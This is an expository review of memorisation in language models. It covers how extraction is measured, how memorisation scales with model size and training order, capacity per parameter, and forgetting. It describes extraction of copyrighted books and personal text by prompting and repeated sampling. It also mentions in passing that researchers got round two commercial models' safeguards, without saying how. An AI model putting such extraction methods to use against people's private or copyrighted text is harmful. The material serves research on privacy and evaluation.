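# Memorisation in Language Models: the Effects of Model Size and Training Order, and What Sudden Changes Mean for Forecasting

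## What memorisation means and how it is measured

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the pieces before it. Developers train it by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until those probabilities fit a very large body of text, called the training data. Most of what the model retains is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual form of a recipe or contract, but some is specific. Given the opening words of a software licence, a psalm or (less often) a page with someone's phone number on it, a model may continue with the exact words of its training data. Memorisation is this retention of specific training text, beyond what the model could predict from general knowledge of language. It matters for copyright, privacy and the interpretation of test results, since a model can score well on a test whose answers it has memorised.

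Memorisation grows with the size of the model. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that a tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages a model could reproduce by 19 percentage points, on a sample that deliberately over-represented repeated text. Other researchers study the effect of size in terms of capacity, the most information, in bits, that a model of a given size can store.

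When a text appears in training probably affects whether the model memorises it, although the best-known result suggests otherwise. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) found memorised passages spread evenly through the training data and concluded that order has little effect. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted texts at chosen points in the training of 1-billion-parameter models. The finished model had not memorised the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of training, but it retained more when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they appeared throughout.

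Small models can be used to forecast only part of what a large model will memorise or be able to do. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) found that a 12-billion-parameter model memorised 95.6% of the passages that a 70-million-parameter model had memorised, but those made up only 19.7% of the larger model's total. Abilities can also change suddenly with model size or training time, and a forecaster who has only small models then has little to extrapolate from. In the Pythia models, for example, accuracy on a term became linked to how often it occurs in the training data only after 65,000 training steps, and mostly in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters.

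### How a model is trained

Models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. In the data that Carlini and colleagues used, fifty tokens came to about 127 characters, or 25 words. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

The loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit a text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a passage, it is the average of the losses on its tokens. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

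Training proceeds in steps. At each step the software takes a batch of text, computes the loss on it, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The learning rate sets the size of the shift. It usually follows a schedule, commonly a short warm-up in which the rate rises, then a long decline along a cosine curve. Late steps therefore change the model less than most earlier ones do. A text's position in training thus affects both how strongly the model is adjusted towards that text and how much training remains to overwrite it. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some step, which lets researchers later measure what the model could do at that point.

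Large models are typically trained in a single pass over shuffled data. Shuffling makes the effect of training order easier to study, because early and late text are then alike on average, so a difference in retention between them cannot come from a difference in the kind of text. Some sentences still occur more than once in a single pass, because the web contains repeated text and so do datasets drawn from it.

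### Exact reproduction

The most widely used test prompts the model with the first k tokens of a passage from its training data and checks whether it reproduces the next ℓ tokens exactly. If all ℓ tokens match, the passage is extractable. The model generates by greedy decoding, outputting the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same result.

The values of k and ℓ are conventions, and the number of sequences counted as extractable depends on the prompt length. With ℓ set at 50, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their test passages from a model of 6 billion parameters when the prompt was 50 tokens long, and 65% when it was 450. Biderman and colleagues "largely arbitrarily" set both values at 32 for the Pythia models. They tested only the first 64 tokens of each training sequence of about 2,000, so their counts cover roughly 3% of the text.

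The memorisation score softens the yes-or-no verdict into a fraction. Write s for the true tokens and g for the tokens the model generates:

score = (1/ℓ) × Σ 1[s(k+i) = g(k+i)], summed over i = 1 … ℓ

The bracket equals 1 where the two tokens match and 0 where they differ. A score of 1 means that the sequence is extractable.

The invented sentence "The ferry to Skellan leaves at nine every second Tuesday" has ten tokens if each word is one token. With k = 4 and ℓ = 6, the prompt is "The ferry to Skellan", and the score is the fraction of the next six tokens that the model gets right, compared position by position. A model that continues "leaves at nine every other Tuesday" gets five of the six right and scores 0.83. A model that continues "leaves daily at nine every second" also produces five of the six correct words, but it scores 0.17 because the extra "daily" pushes four of them out of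 place. A model can therefore score low even when it reproduces most of the text.

### The probability given to a text

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including those it does not output. Multiplying the probabilities of the right tokens gives the probability of the whole continuation, a much finer instrument than a match. Suppose that the model trains on the ferry sentence, with these (invented) results:

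| Right token | Probability before | Probability after | Top choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves | 0.5 | 0.9 | leaves |
| at | 0.8 | 0.9 | at |
| nine | 0.1 | 0.6 | nine |
| every | 0.2 | 0.7 | every |
| second | 0.1 | 0.4 | other (0.5) |
| Tuesday | 0.2 | 0.8 | Tuesday |

The probability of the continuation rises nearly 700-fold, from 0.00016 to about 0.11, and the loss falls from 1.46 to 0.37. By ordinary standards, the model has learned something from the sentence. But the sentence is still not extractable, because at one position the right token is only the second most likely.

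This happens with real text too. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage on which the largest Pythia model, prompted with 50 tokens, gets the next 36 right under greedy decoding. The model ranks the true 37th token second, so greedy decoding picks a different token and the passage fails the test. If each token is instead sampled from the 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, the model produces the complete 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time. Someone who could repeat the query would have about an even chance of getting it within four tries.

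To count memorised texts from their probabilities, researchers must choose a threshold. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes 0.001, a threshold from earlier work, as very conservative. Over fifty tokens, it requires an average probability of about 0.87 per token, and few texts are that predictable unless the model has memorised them. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) says that a greedy match is good evidence of memorisation, but that the probability test should miss fewer cases.

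Wei and colleagues, who controlled how many copies of each text went into training, show most clearly how much the choice of measure matters. For Wikipedia passages, their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens showed a significant drop in loss at 4 copies, but exact reproduction showed no effect until 16. Two researchers could therefore measure the same model correctly and still disagree about whether it had memorised a text with 4 copies.

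The exact test is also a little unreliable. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, drew sequences from the published lists of what the Pythia models memorised and could not reproduce 10–20% of them. A small fraction of tokens accounted for the failures, and they suspect tiny numerical differences in hardware and software. They also found that the test detects memorisation late. After 10,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 1-billion-parameter model already ranked the right token first for more than 80% of the tokens in sequences it would later memorise, against somewhat over 40% in comparison texts. The samples were small (32 sequences of each type), but the direction fits the ferry example, where the model learns most of a passage before it can predict every token.

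### Counterfactual memorisation

Neither a match nor a high probability shows that the model got the text from its training data. It might have guessed. Counterfactual memorisation deals with this directly, by asking how much better a model predicts a text because that text was in its data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a text x as

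mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models that trained on x − average accuracy on x of models that did not

where accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. To estimate it they trained 400 models for each of three datasets, every one on a random quarter of about two million documents. One news item in capital letters scored 0.65. Two near-identical notices about stock options scored 0.04, since a model that had never trained on them could fill in the template from the many others like them.

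Training 400 copies of a large model is impractical. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) instead tracks one model through its checkpoints. The method measures how the log-probability of a group of texts changes once the model has trained on them, then subtracts the change over the same period for texts outside the training data. The difference is the effect of training on the group. The method gives only group averages, so it can't measure memorisation of a single passage.

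Lesci and colleagues also point out that the exact test relies on the assumption that a model would never have reproduced the passage without training on it. This is safe for long, unusual passages but not for predictable ones. Carlini and colleagues estimated the size of the problem by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, an older model with different training data. It completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases, while a model of similar size that had trained on the passages completed 40%. So most, but not all, of what the exact test finds is real memorisation.

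The disagreement over training order comes partly from these definitions. Biderman and colleagues counted exact matches and found no effect of a text's position in training. Lesci and colleagues measured changes in log-probability in models from the same family and did find an effect. They suggest that the different measures and statistical methods explain the discrepancy. This seems plausible, because coming late in training could make a text much more probable but still leave it one token short of an exact match.

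### The Pythia suite

Much of the evidence comes from these models, which a project led by the research group EleutherAI built and released for study. The suite has eight sizes: 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, then 1, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. All of them were trained in the same order on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. Each batch held 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from early steps between 1 and 512, and one from every 1,000 steps after that.

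Training ran for about 300 billion tokens. The full Pile contains 334 billion, so the standard models never complete a full pass through it. A second set of models, in the same eight sizes, trained for the same number of tokens on a copy of the Pile from which the developers had removed near-duplicates. That copy contains only 207 billion tokens, so training makes about one and a half passes through it. The second pass repeats roughly half of the text, which makes it harder to study the effect of training order in the finished models. Lesci and colleagues therefore stop their main analysis at the end of the first pass.

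The models also differ in peak learning rate, which falls from 0.001 in the smallest to 0.00012 in the largest. This is normal practice, but it means that a comparison across sizes is also a comparison across learning rates.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng et al., 2024) sorts the sequences that the Pythia models could reproduce into three kinds. Recitation covers text with at least 6 duplicates in the training data, such as licences, liturgy and web-page boilerplate. Reconstruction covers text that follows a simple pattern, either repeating ("Go Go Go") or counting upwards, which a model could complete without having been trained on it. Recollection covers the remaining text, which is neither common nor obviously predictable.

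Recitation makes up the majority of memorised sequences at every model size examined, even though the models were trained on deduplicated data. Deduplication removes near-duplicate documents, but it does not remove a licence that appears in thousands of otherwise different documents. Recollection grows fastest with size, from 4.5% of memorised sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in the 12-billion-parameter model. Reconstruction hardly grows, which suggests that the smallest model already handles simple patterns about as well as the largest.

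Recollection is the kind of memorisation that matters most for privacy and is hardest to confirm. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined the rarest 6% of a sample of sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorised. They attributed 54% to templates whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, 21% to slight variants of other texts, 17% to patterns such as number sequences, and 8% to combinations of common phrases. Either the count of copies was too low, because a search for exact strings misses copies that differ by even a comma, or a checkpoint from before the text appeared in training could already produce it. When they inserted new passages into the training data just once, the same model reproduced about 12 tokens at best. They think apparent memorisation of a long passage after one exposure is probably an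 illusion in models of this size. Some texts can still count as recollection, since the category allows up to five duplicates, but these findings suggest that some of the texts in it are more common than they appear.

Duplication makes a text easier to extract, but Zhang and colleagues found that counterfactual memorisation falls as near-duplicates increase (a correlation of −0.39 among texts that had any), because a model trained without one copy still trains on the others. Duplication also makes the effects of training order harder to study. A passage with two hundred copies in a shuffled dataset appears at two hundred points in training, so it makes little sense to ask whether it came early or late.

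## How much text released models of different sizes reproduce

The most direct way to study the effect of size is to run the exact test on finished models of different sizes and compare the counts. This requires no new training, so researchers can test models they could never afford to build. But they can't control what else the developers changed between models, and their choice of passages heavily affects the counts.

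### The slope in the GPT-Neo models

Carlini and colleagues set the pattern for such studies in 2022 by testing the GPT-Neo family, four models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile. Testing the largest model on the whole Pile would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so they drew samples. Heavily repeated passages are so rare that a random sample of 50,000 would contain almost none. To measure the effect of repetition, they grouped passages by how often they occur, such as 6 to 8 times or 724 to 861 times, and drew 1,000 from each group. They did this for each of ten lengths from 50 to 500 tokens, which gave about 500,000 passages.

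The 19-point rise per tenfold increase in size comes from this sample. For any two sizes M and N, it gives

share at size N = share at size M + 19 × log₁₀(N/M)

The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed 40% of the passages. The largest model is 4.6 times its size, and the logarithm of 4.6 is 0.66, so the formula gives it about 13 points more, or 53%. The smallest model is about a tenth the size of the 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the formula gives it about 21%. Each doubling in size adds 5.7 points. The fit is very close (R² of 99.8%), but it is based on only four models. The line can't stay straight indefinitely, because it would reach 100% a little below 2 trillion parameters and zero at about 10 million.

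These percentages describe the weighted sample, not the Pile as a whole. When Carlini and colleagues drew passages at random and prompted the models with 950 tokens of each, the largest model completed 7% and the smallest 4%. The 48-fold increase in size added only 3 percentage points, compared with 32 in the weighted sample. GPT-2 XL, again used as a control, completed 2%, so a good part of these low figures is predictable text. On the weighted sample, larger GPT-2 models did no better than smaller ones. This is the best evidence that the increase with model size comes from memorisation, since better guessing should have helped the larger GPT-2 models too.

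The share of text reproduced also rises with the logarithm of both the number of copies in the training data and the prompt length. Models rarely reproduce passages that occur only a few times. For the largest model, each doubling of prompt length adds about 10 percentage points. Doubling the prompt length therefore reveals more memorised text than doubling the model size adds, and the results of two studies with different prompt lengths can differ by more than the effect they measure.

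Larger models also reproduced more text in the other families that Carlini and colleagues tested, but the amount varied between families. The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated dataset that only partly overlaps with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did, despite being more than 500 times larger. Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether careful preparation of the data had prevented memorisation or the OPT models had memorised other text instead.

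### Pythia and five other families

The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because they share training data. In a pilot test of 1,000 sequences, *Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that memorisation rose about threefold from the 70-million- to the 12-billion-parameter model. This is weak evidence about the rate in ordinary text, because the sequences came from a published list of ones that Pythia models could already reproduce. The test also used a looser standard than exact reproduction, counting a sequence as memorised if the output contained more than half of its pairs of neighbouring tokens.

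*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, of 20 models from six families whose training data is public: Pythia, three generations of OLMo, OpenLLaMA, and StarCoder, which trained only on code. From each domain of a family's data, such as GitHub, Wikipedia or court opinions, they sampled 300,000 sequences, prompted the models with 32 tokens and checked whether they reproduced the next 32. In every family the larger models reproduced more. The last column of this table, calculated from their counts, gives the factor by which the number of extractable sequences grows when model size grows tenfold.

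| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Extractable sequences | Factor per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million to 12 billion | 2,278 to 10,647 | 2.3 |
| OLMo1 | 1 to 7 billion | 5,785 to 11,287 | 2.2 |
| OLMo2 | 1 to 32 billion | 39,219 to 96,284 | 1.8 |
| OLMo3 | 7 to 32 billion | about 164,000 to 245,000 | 1.8 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 22,855 to 31,365 | 1.6 |
| StarCoder | 1 to 7 billion | 426,831 to 524,708 | 1.3 |

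A model with ten times the parameters yields between a third more extractable text and a little over twice as much. These modest factors are roughly comparable between families, but the totals are not, because the number of domains ranges from 6 for OpenLLaMA to 48 for OLMo3.

The Pythia counts flatten markedly as the models get larger, although Chen and colleagues describe the rise as near log-linear. The counts go from 2,278 at 160 million parameters to 5,860 at 410 million and 8,368 at 1 billion, and then only to 9,147 at 2.8 billion, 10,531 at 6.9 billion and 10,647 at 12 billion. The twelvefold increase in size from 1 billion to 12 billion adds 27%. In an earlier paper, *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models*, the same researchers (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2024) found a similar pattern in the deduplicated Pythia models. Memorisation rose clearly more from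 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters than from there to 12 billion, which they take as a sign that it has a maximum capacity.

The flattening has at least two other possible explanations. The larger Pythia models were trained with a lower learning rate, and the prompts were short. The 2024 paper found that longer prompts raise the count more in larger models, so a 32-token prompt may miss more of what a 12-billion-parameter model has memorised than of what a small one has. Controlled training runs are a better way to measure capacity per parameter.

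Larger models also reproduce a different mix of text. In the smallest Pythia model of the 2026 comparison, 91% of the extractable sequences came from GitHub and 2% from general web pages. In the largest, the shares were 79% and 13%. The count for GitHub grew fourfold, from 2,082 to 8,380, while the count for web pages grew 28-fold, from 51 to 1,427. Because code dominates the overall total, that total understates how fast memorisation of ordinary prose grows with model size.

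Reproduction rates differ far more between model families than between sizes. Chen and colleagues report a gap of up to a hundredfold, with StarCoder reproducing nearly 10% of its sampled sequences and OLMo1 the smallest share. Much of this gap comes from the choice of domains. Assuming every domain supplied its full 300,000 sequences, the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder model reproduced about 8.3% of its sample and the OLMo1 model of the same size about 0.2%, a gap of about 40-fold. On code alone, OLMo1 reproduced 1.3%, which cuts the gap to about sixfold. Under the same assumption, the Pythia, OLMo2 and OpenLLaMA models of about this size reproduced 2.8%, 4.6% and 5.4% of their code samples. StarCoder's rate also varied by programming language, from 0.3% for R to 25% for Scala.

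These counts also lack a control like GPT-2. At 7 billion parameters, most of OLMo2's extractable text comes from FLAN, a collection of exercises built from templates, and a model might complete many of those without having memorised the particular example. Predictable text probably adds more to the counts in some model families than in others, but these data don't show how much.

### What repeated sampling recovers

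All of these counts come from greedy decoding. Carlini and colleagues tested whether this mattered by using beam search, which keeps many candidate continuations at once and returns the most probable one it finds. With 100 candidates, the share of passages reproduced rose by just under 2 percentage points on average. But beam search also returns only one continuation, so it still misses passages whose true continuation is likely but not the most likely.

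Hayes and colleagues therefore define extraction by two numbers, n and p: a passage counts if at least one of n independent attempts reproduces it with probability p or more. Let q be the probability of success in one attempt. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the condition is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) solves this for the number of attempts:

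n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

For example, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model fails the greedy test on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, but *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* puts the probability of the exact continuation at 0.143. At that probability, five attempts give a better-than-even chance of success and 20 give a 95% chance. A passage at the common threshold of 0.001 would need 693 attempts for a better-than-even chance and 2,995 for a 95% chance. Both passages count as extractable under the probability test, but someone typing prompts by hand could easily extract only the first.

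Counting near-exact copies raises the estimates further. Two other continuations of the *Gatsby* passage, one of them the greedy output, differ from the original by only a few tokens. The probability of generating either of these or the exact text is at least 0.358, so seven attempts are enough for a 95% chance of getting one of the three. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model passes the probability test on 1.42% of Wikipedia passages when the match must be exact and on 2.57% when a few edits are allowed. For some passages, the exact continuation has zero probability while the near-exact versions have a combined probability of more than 0.85.

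Developers have used the greedy test in release reports for Gemini and Llama, and Hayes and colleagues warn that its results could differ substantially from what users see. An exact greedy rate is best read as a lower bound. It can still be used to compare two models if both were tested on the same passages and prompts and greedy decoding misses a similar share of the memorised text in each.

### Whole books

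*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports tests of 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The researchers drew half of the books at random and chose the other half, which included popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They took a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, prompted the model with the first 50 tokens, and computed the probability that it would produce the last 50. Coverage is the share of a book's characters that fall within at least one 50-token continuation whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

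On random passages from Books3, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model passed the test only about 0.6% of the time. Yet it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of the first Harry Potter book, where coverage was 96% at the usual threshold of 0.001. Even at a threshold of 0.5, where two attempts would be enough on average, coverage of *Harry Potter* was 43%. Given a few words from the book's first line, the model produced a nearly exact copy of the whole text. But coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, so a single rate for a model is a very poor guide to how much of a particular work it has memorised.

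The researchers also ran the test on Llama models with books published in 2025, which the models could not have memorised because their training data ended earlier. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no continuation came close to the threshold. Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, likewise reproduced only widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. High coverage of a book is therefore hard to explain by good guessing, although the model may have memorised copies from sources other than Books3.

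Larger models usually reproduced more of a given book, but not always. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel, coverage at the 0.5 threshold was 0.12% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 0.26% in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Neither had memorised much of the book, and differences this small may be due to a few lines of boilerplate. Prompt length had a much larger effect. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in the Llama model rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. This suggests that many books with intermediate coverage are more thoroughly memorised than the standard test shows.

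The commercial models of 2025 could reproduce books too. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments, which covered 13 books, recovered 10% or less.

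These figures show that large-scale memorisation also occurs in models that are not openly released, but they cannot show an effect of size because the developers do not publish the models' sizes. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and had to get round the safeguards of two, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. A low figure may therefore mean either that the model memorised little or that its safeguards worked, and the researchers decline to rank the four models.

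### Whether newer models memorise less at equal size

Within each size class, each generation of Llama models from Llama 1 to Llama 3 had memorised more of specific books than the one before. For *Harry Potter*, coverage at a threshold of 0.01 was 25% in the 65-billion-parameter Llama 1 model and 91% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Meta trained both on Books3, so the difference cannot come from the book being missing from one model's training data. Other developers' models of similar size memorised less than the newest Llama models. For *The Alchemist*, coverage at a threshold of 0.001 was 49% in Llama 3.1, 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) and 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 (67 billion), although it is not publicly known whether the Qwen and DeepSeek models were trained on Books3.

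The OLMo models give a mixed answer. OLMo2 reproduces more than OLMo1 at equal size, and this holds within single domains. At 7 billion parameters, the count for code rose from 3,952 to 13,729, for a collection of mathematical web pages from 981 to 5,035, and for Wikipedia from 207 to 727. OLMo3 then has a lower overall rate than OLMo2. But OLMo2's sample covers 14 domains, many of them code or mathematics, while half of OLMo3's 48 domains are categories of ordinary web page, which models reproduce less often. Where the two samples roughly correspond, the results point both ways:

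| Domain | Size (parameters) | OLMo2 | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7 billion | 727 | 396 |
| Wikipedia | 32 billion | 2,593 | 1,802 |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 7 billion | 3,603 | 4,239 |
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 32 billion | 5,389 | 6,478 |

So there is no general trend towards less memorisation at equal size, and the choice of domains may explain much of the fall in OLMo3's overall rate.

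Chen and colleagues attribute the differences between families mainly to the amount of training data and the quality of the training method. In their view, a larger corpus lowers the rate in OLMo1 and OLMo3, while better methods raise it in OLMo2 and OLMo3. Both explanations are plausible, but they tested neither. Because the two effects work in opposite directions, together they could explain almost any ranking of the families.

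Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, has better support because researchers have varied it while holding size fixed. Carlini and colleagues compared models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with and without deduplication. Among passages that originally occurred fewer than 35 times, the ordinary model reproduced 3.6% and the model trained without exact repeats reproduced 1.2%. The advantage disappeared for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because deduplication had missed some of the copies. This fits the results for books, where the most thoroughly memorised titles are often popular ones that websites quote at length.

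Comparisons within a model family give the most reliable evidence about the effect of size. They agree that larger models reproduce more training text, but not on how much more, because developers often change more than the number of parameters even within a family. For example, GPT-J, the largest model in the GPT-Neo comparison, came from a separate project. Across families, the amount of data, the length of training and the number of copies of each text in the data all vary at once, so counting what finished models reproduce cannot separate their effects.

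## How much models store and how fast in controlled training runs

Researchers who train the models themselves can separate these effects because they know which texts went into training and how often, and can change the number of parameters while keeping everything else fixed. Training is expensive, so most of these models are small, from under a million to a few hundred million parameters, and much of the data is random or artificial.

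### Capacity on random text

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences to separate memorisation from general knowledge of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently from 2,048 equally likely options. No token helps predict another, so a model can beat chance only by storing the sequence.

Random data also have an exactly known information content. A choice among 2,048 equally likely tokens carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the trained model gives the sequence a probability p, a compression program that uses the model's predictions can write it in −log₂ p bits. The saving is the amount that the model has memorised:

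memorised bits = 704 − (−log₂ p)

A model that spreads its probability evenly over all tokens scores zero, and a model that predicts every token with certainty scores 704. The sum of the scores over all sequences is the total the model has stored.

Morris and colleagues trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps each, on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised small datasets completely. On larger datasets, the total amount memorised rose to a ceiling, the model's capacity, and adding more data did not raise it. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached its ceiling at 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which is the content of about 36,000 sequences. Across 16 model shapes, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter, with a range from 2.9 to 3.9, and the paper's headline figure is about 3.6. These are lower bounds, because training may not find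 the best possible parameters. Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only to 3.83, so the models used few of the extra bits for storage.

On ordinary text, some of the saving comes from general knowledge. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each model with a reference model that had trained on much more text of the same kind:

memorised bits = log₂(probability under the model / probability under the reference model)

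The count is zero if the reference model predicts the text better. If the reference model gives the ferry sentence its earlier probability of 0.00016 and the trained model gives it 0.11, the trained model holds about 9.4 bits about that sentence in particular.

The experiment used short sequences from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, with all duplicates removed. When the dataset was small, the models memorised it and predicted new text badly. The loss on new text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. Beyond that point, the models also stored less about each sequence. One theory in the paper is that a model with no room left for individual texts has to store what they have in common. The timing fits that theory, though the experiment does not test the mechanism directly.

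### What a billion parameters can hold

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. The Pythia model of that size trained on about 300 billion tokens. A token of ordinary text carries far less than 11 bits, because much of language is predictable. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) put the typical loss of an 800-million-parameter model at 2.0 nats per token, or 2.9 bits. At 2.9 bits per token, the Pythia training data contain about 870 billion bits that can't be predicted from general knowledge of language. If the model stored nothing else, it could hold 0.4% of them, equivalent to about 1.2 billion tokens.

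The same arithmetic for other models shows how much depends on the amount of data:

| Model | Training tokens | Capacity in bits | Capacity per training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 300 billion | 3.6 billion | 0.012 bits |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 300 billion | 43 billion | 0.14 bits |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 29 billion | 0.002 bits |

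These figures are upper limits, because grammar and facts take up much of a useful model's capacity. But a model needs to store a repeated text only once. So when many passages in its data are copies of one another, it can reproduce a larger share of the passages than the share of the data's information it can store.

Morris and colleagues also tested whether the ratio of capacity to data matters in larger models. They used membership inference, which uses a text's loss to guess whether the text was in the training data. From their small models they derived a formula for how often such guesses succeed, then trained GPT-2 models of 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters on datasets of chosen sizes. On a scale where 0.5 means pure guessing, membership inference on the larger model scored 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96, against predictions of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The largest error was in the smaller model,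 with a score of 0.66 against a prediction of 0.75. For a model with 100 or more training tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that guesses about an average text will be no better than chance. This agrees with the arithmetic above, in which almost no capacity is left for any one text.

### Exposures and forgetting

Capacity limits how much a model can store, and a model may need many exposures to a text (occurrences of it in training) before storing it. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted a token as memorised if it was the model's top choice given the text before it. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles with about 103 million tokens, larger models needed fewer passes through the data to get 90% of the tokens right. The result held when the learning rate was fixed,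 so differences in learning rate don't explain it. Larger models also memorised more before they began to overfit (before their predictions on new text got worse).

The measure is accuracy on the training data, so it includes tokens that a good model would guess anyway. Such guesses matter little at the 90% threshold, because no model correctly predicts 90% of the tokens in new prose. They have more effect in a second experiment on 39 billion tokens, where repeated passes would have taken too much compute and the thresholds had to be lower. Larger models reached these thresholds in fewer updates, but some of their lead probably came from learning the language faster. Models trained to fill in blanks rather than continue a text were an exception. On WikiText-103, the smaller ones reached low thresholds sooner, and the larger ones were faster only at thresholds above roughly 60 to 70%.

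The models memorised nouns, names and numbers before verbs and adjectives. Tirumala and colleagues suspect that nouns, names and numbers serve as labels for a particular passage. When they put a unique number in front of every training example, the models did memorise faster.

To measure forgetting, they paused a model's training, trained it once on a batch of text from outside its training set, and then returned to the ordinary data. Accuracy on the special batch fell quickly, then more slowly, and levelled off. They call its lowest value the forgetting baseline. The baseline rose steadily with model size, which they read as larger models forgetting less. Repeating the special batch several times in a row raised the baseline by around a hundredth, while spacing out the repetitions made almost no difference. In the 125-million-parameter model, the baseline was nearly the same whether the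 batch came in the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass through the data.

The forgetting baseline should rise with model size whether or not memories last longer, because a larger model would predict more of the special batch correctly even if it had never trained on it. The 90% threshold avoids this problem. Measuring how much of the rise comes from memory would require a comparison with a model that skipped the batch, as in counterfactual memorisation.

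Later work supports the claim about forgetting more firmly than the claim about speed. Eichin and colleagues say that their results for the Pythia models contradict faster memorisation in larger models, though they agree that larger models forget less. But they drew a separate sample of memorised sequences for each model, so the larger models' samples may contain harder passages. In *Latent Taxonomies* (2026), however, larger Pythia models memorised faster during continued training, averaged over three runs per size, but were slower to generalise correctly from what they had learned.

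One explanation for better retention is that different parts of the data compete for the same parameters. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, worked this out in a simplified model that learns 32 tasks at once and can keep only a limited number of features, the internal signals it uses to make predictions. Each feature has a utility:

utility = frequency of the task × how much the feature explains within that task

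A model with room for N features ends up with the N most useful. In an invented example with two tasks, the common task makes up 10% of the data, and its features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The rare task makes up 0.25%, and its best feature has strength 1. That feature's utility is 0.0025 (0.25% × 1), which ranks it between the common task's sixth feature (0.0028) and its seventh (0.0020). The model therefore needs room for at least seven features to include any from the rare task.

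They then withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time. Small models learned a little each time the task appeared and forgot it before the next appearance, while large models kept most of what they had learned and built on it. When they inserted invented tasks into the training data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones, and in these models updates for different tasks interfered with each other less. The experiments used tasks rather than passages of text, but a passage that occurs a few times in a large dataset is much like a rare task.

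### Learning to memorise

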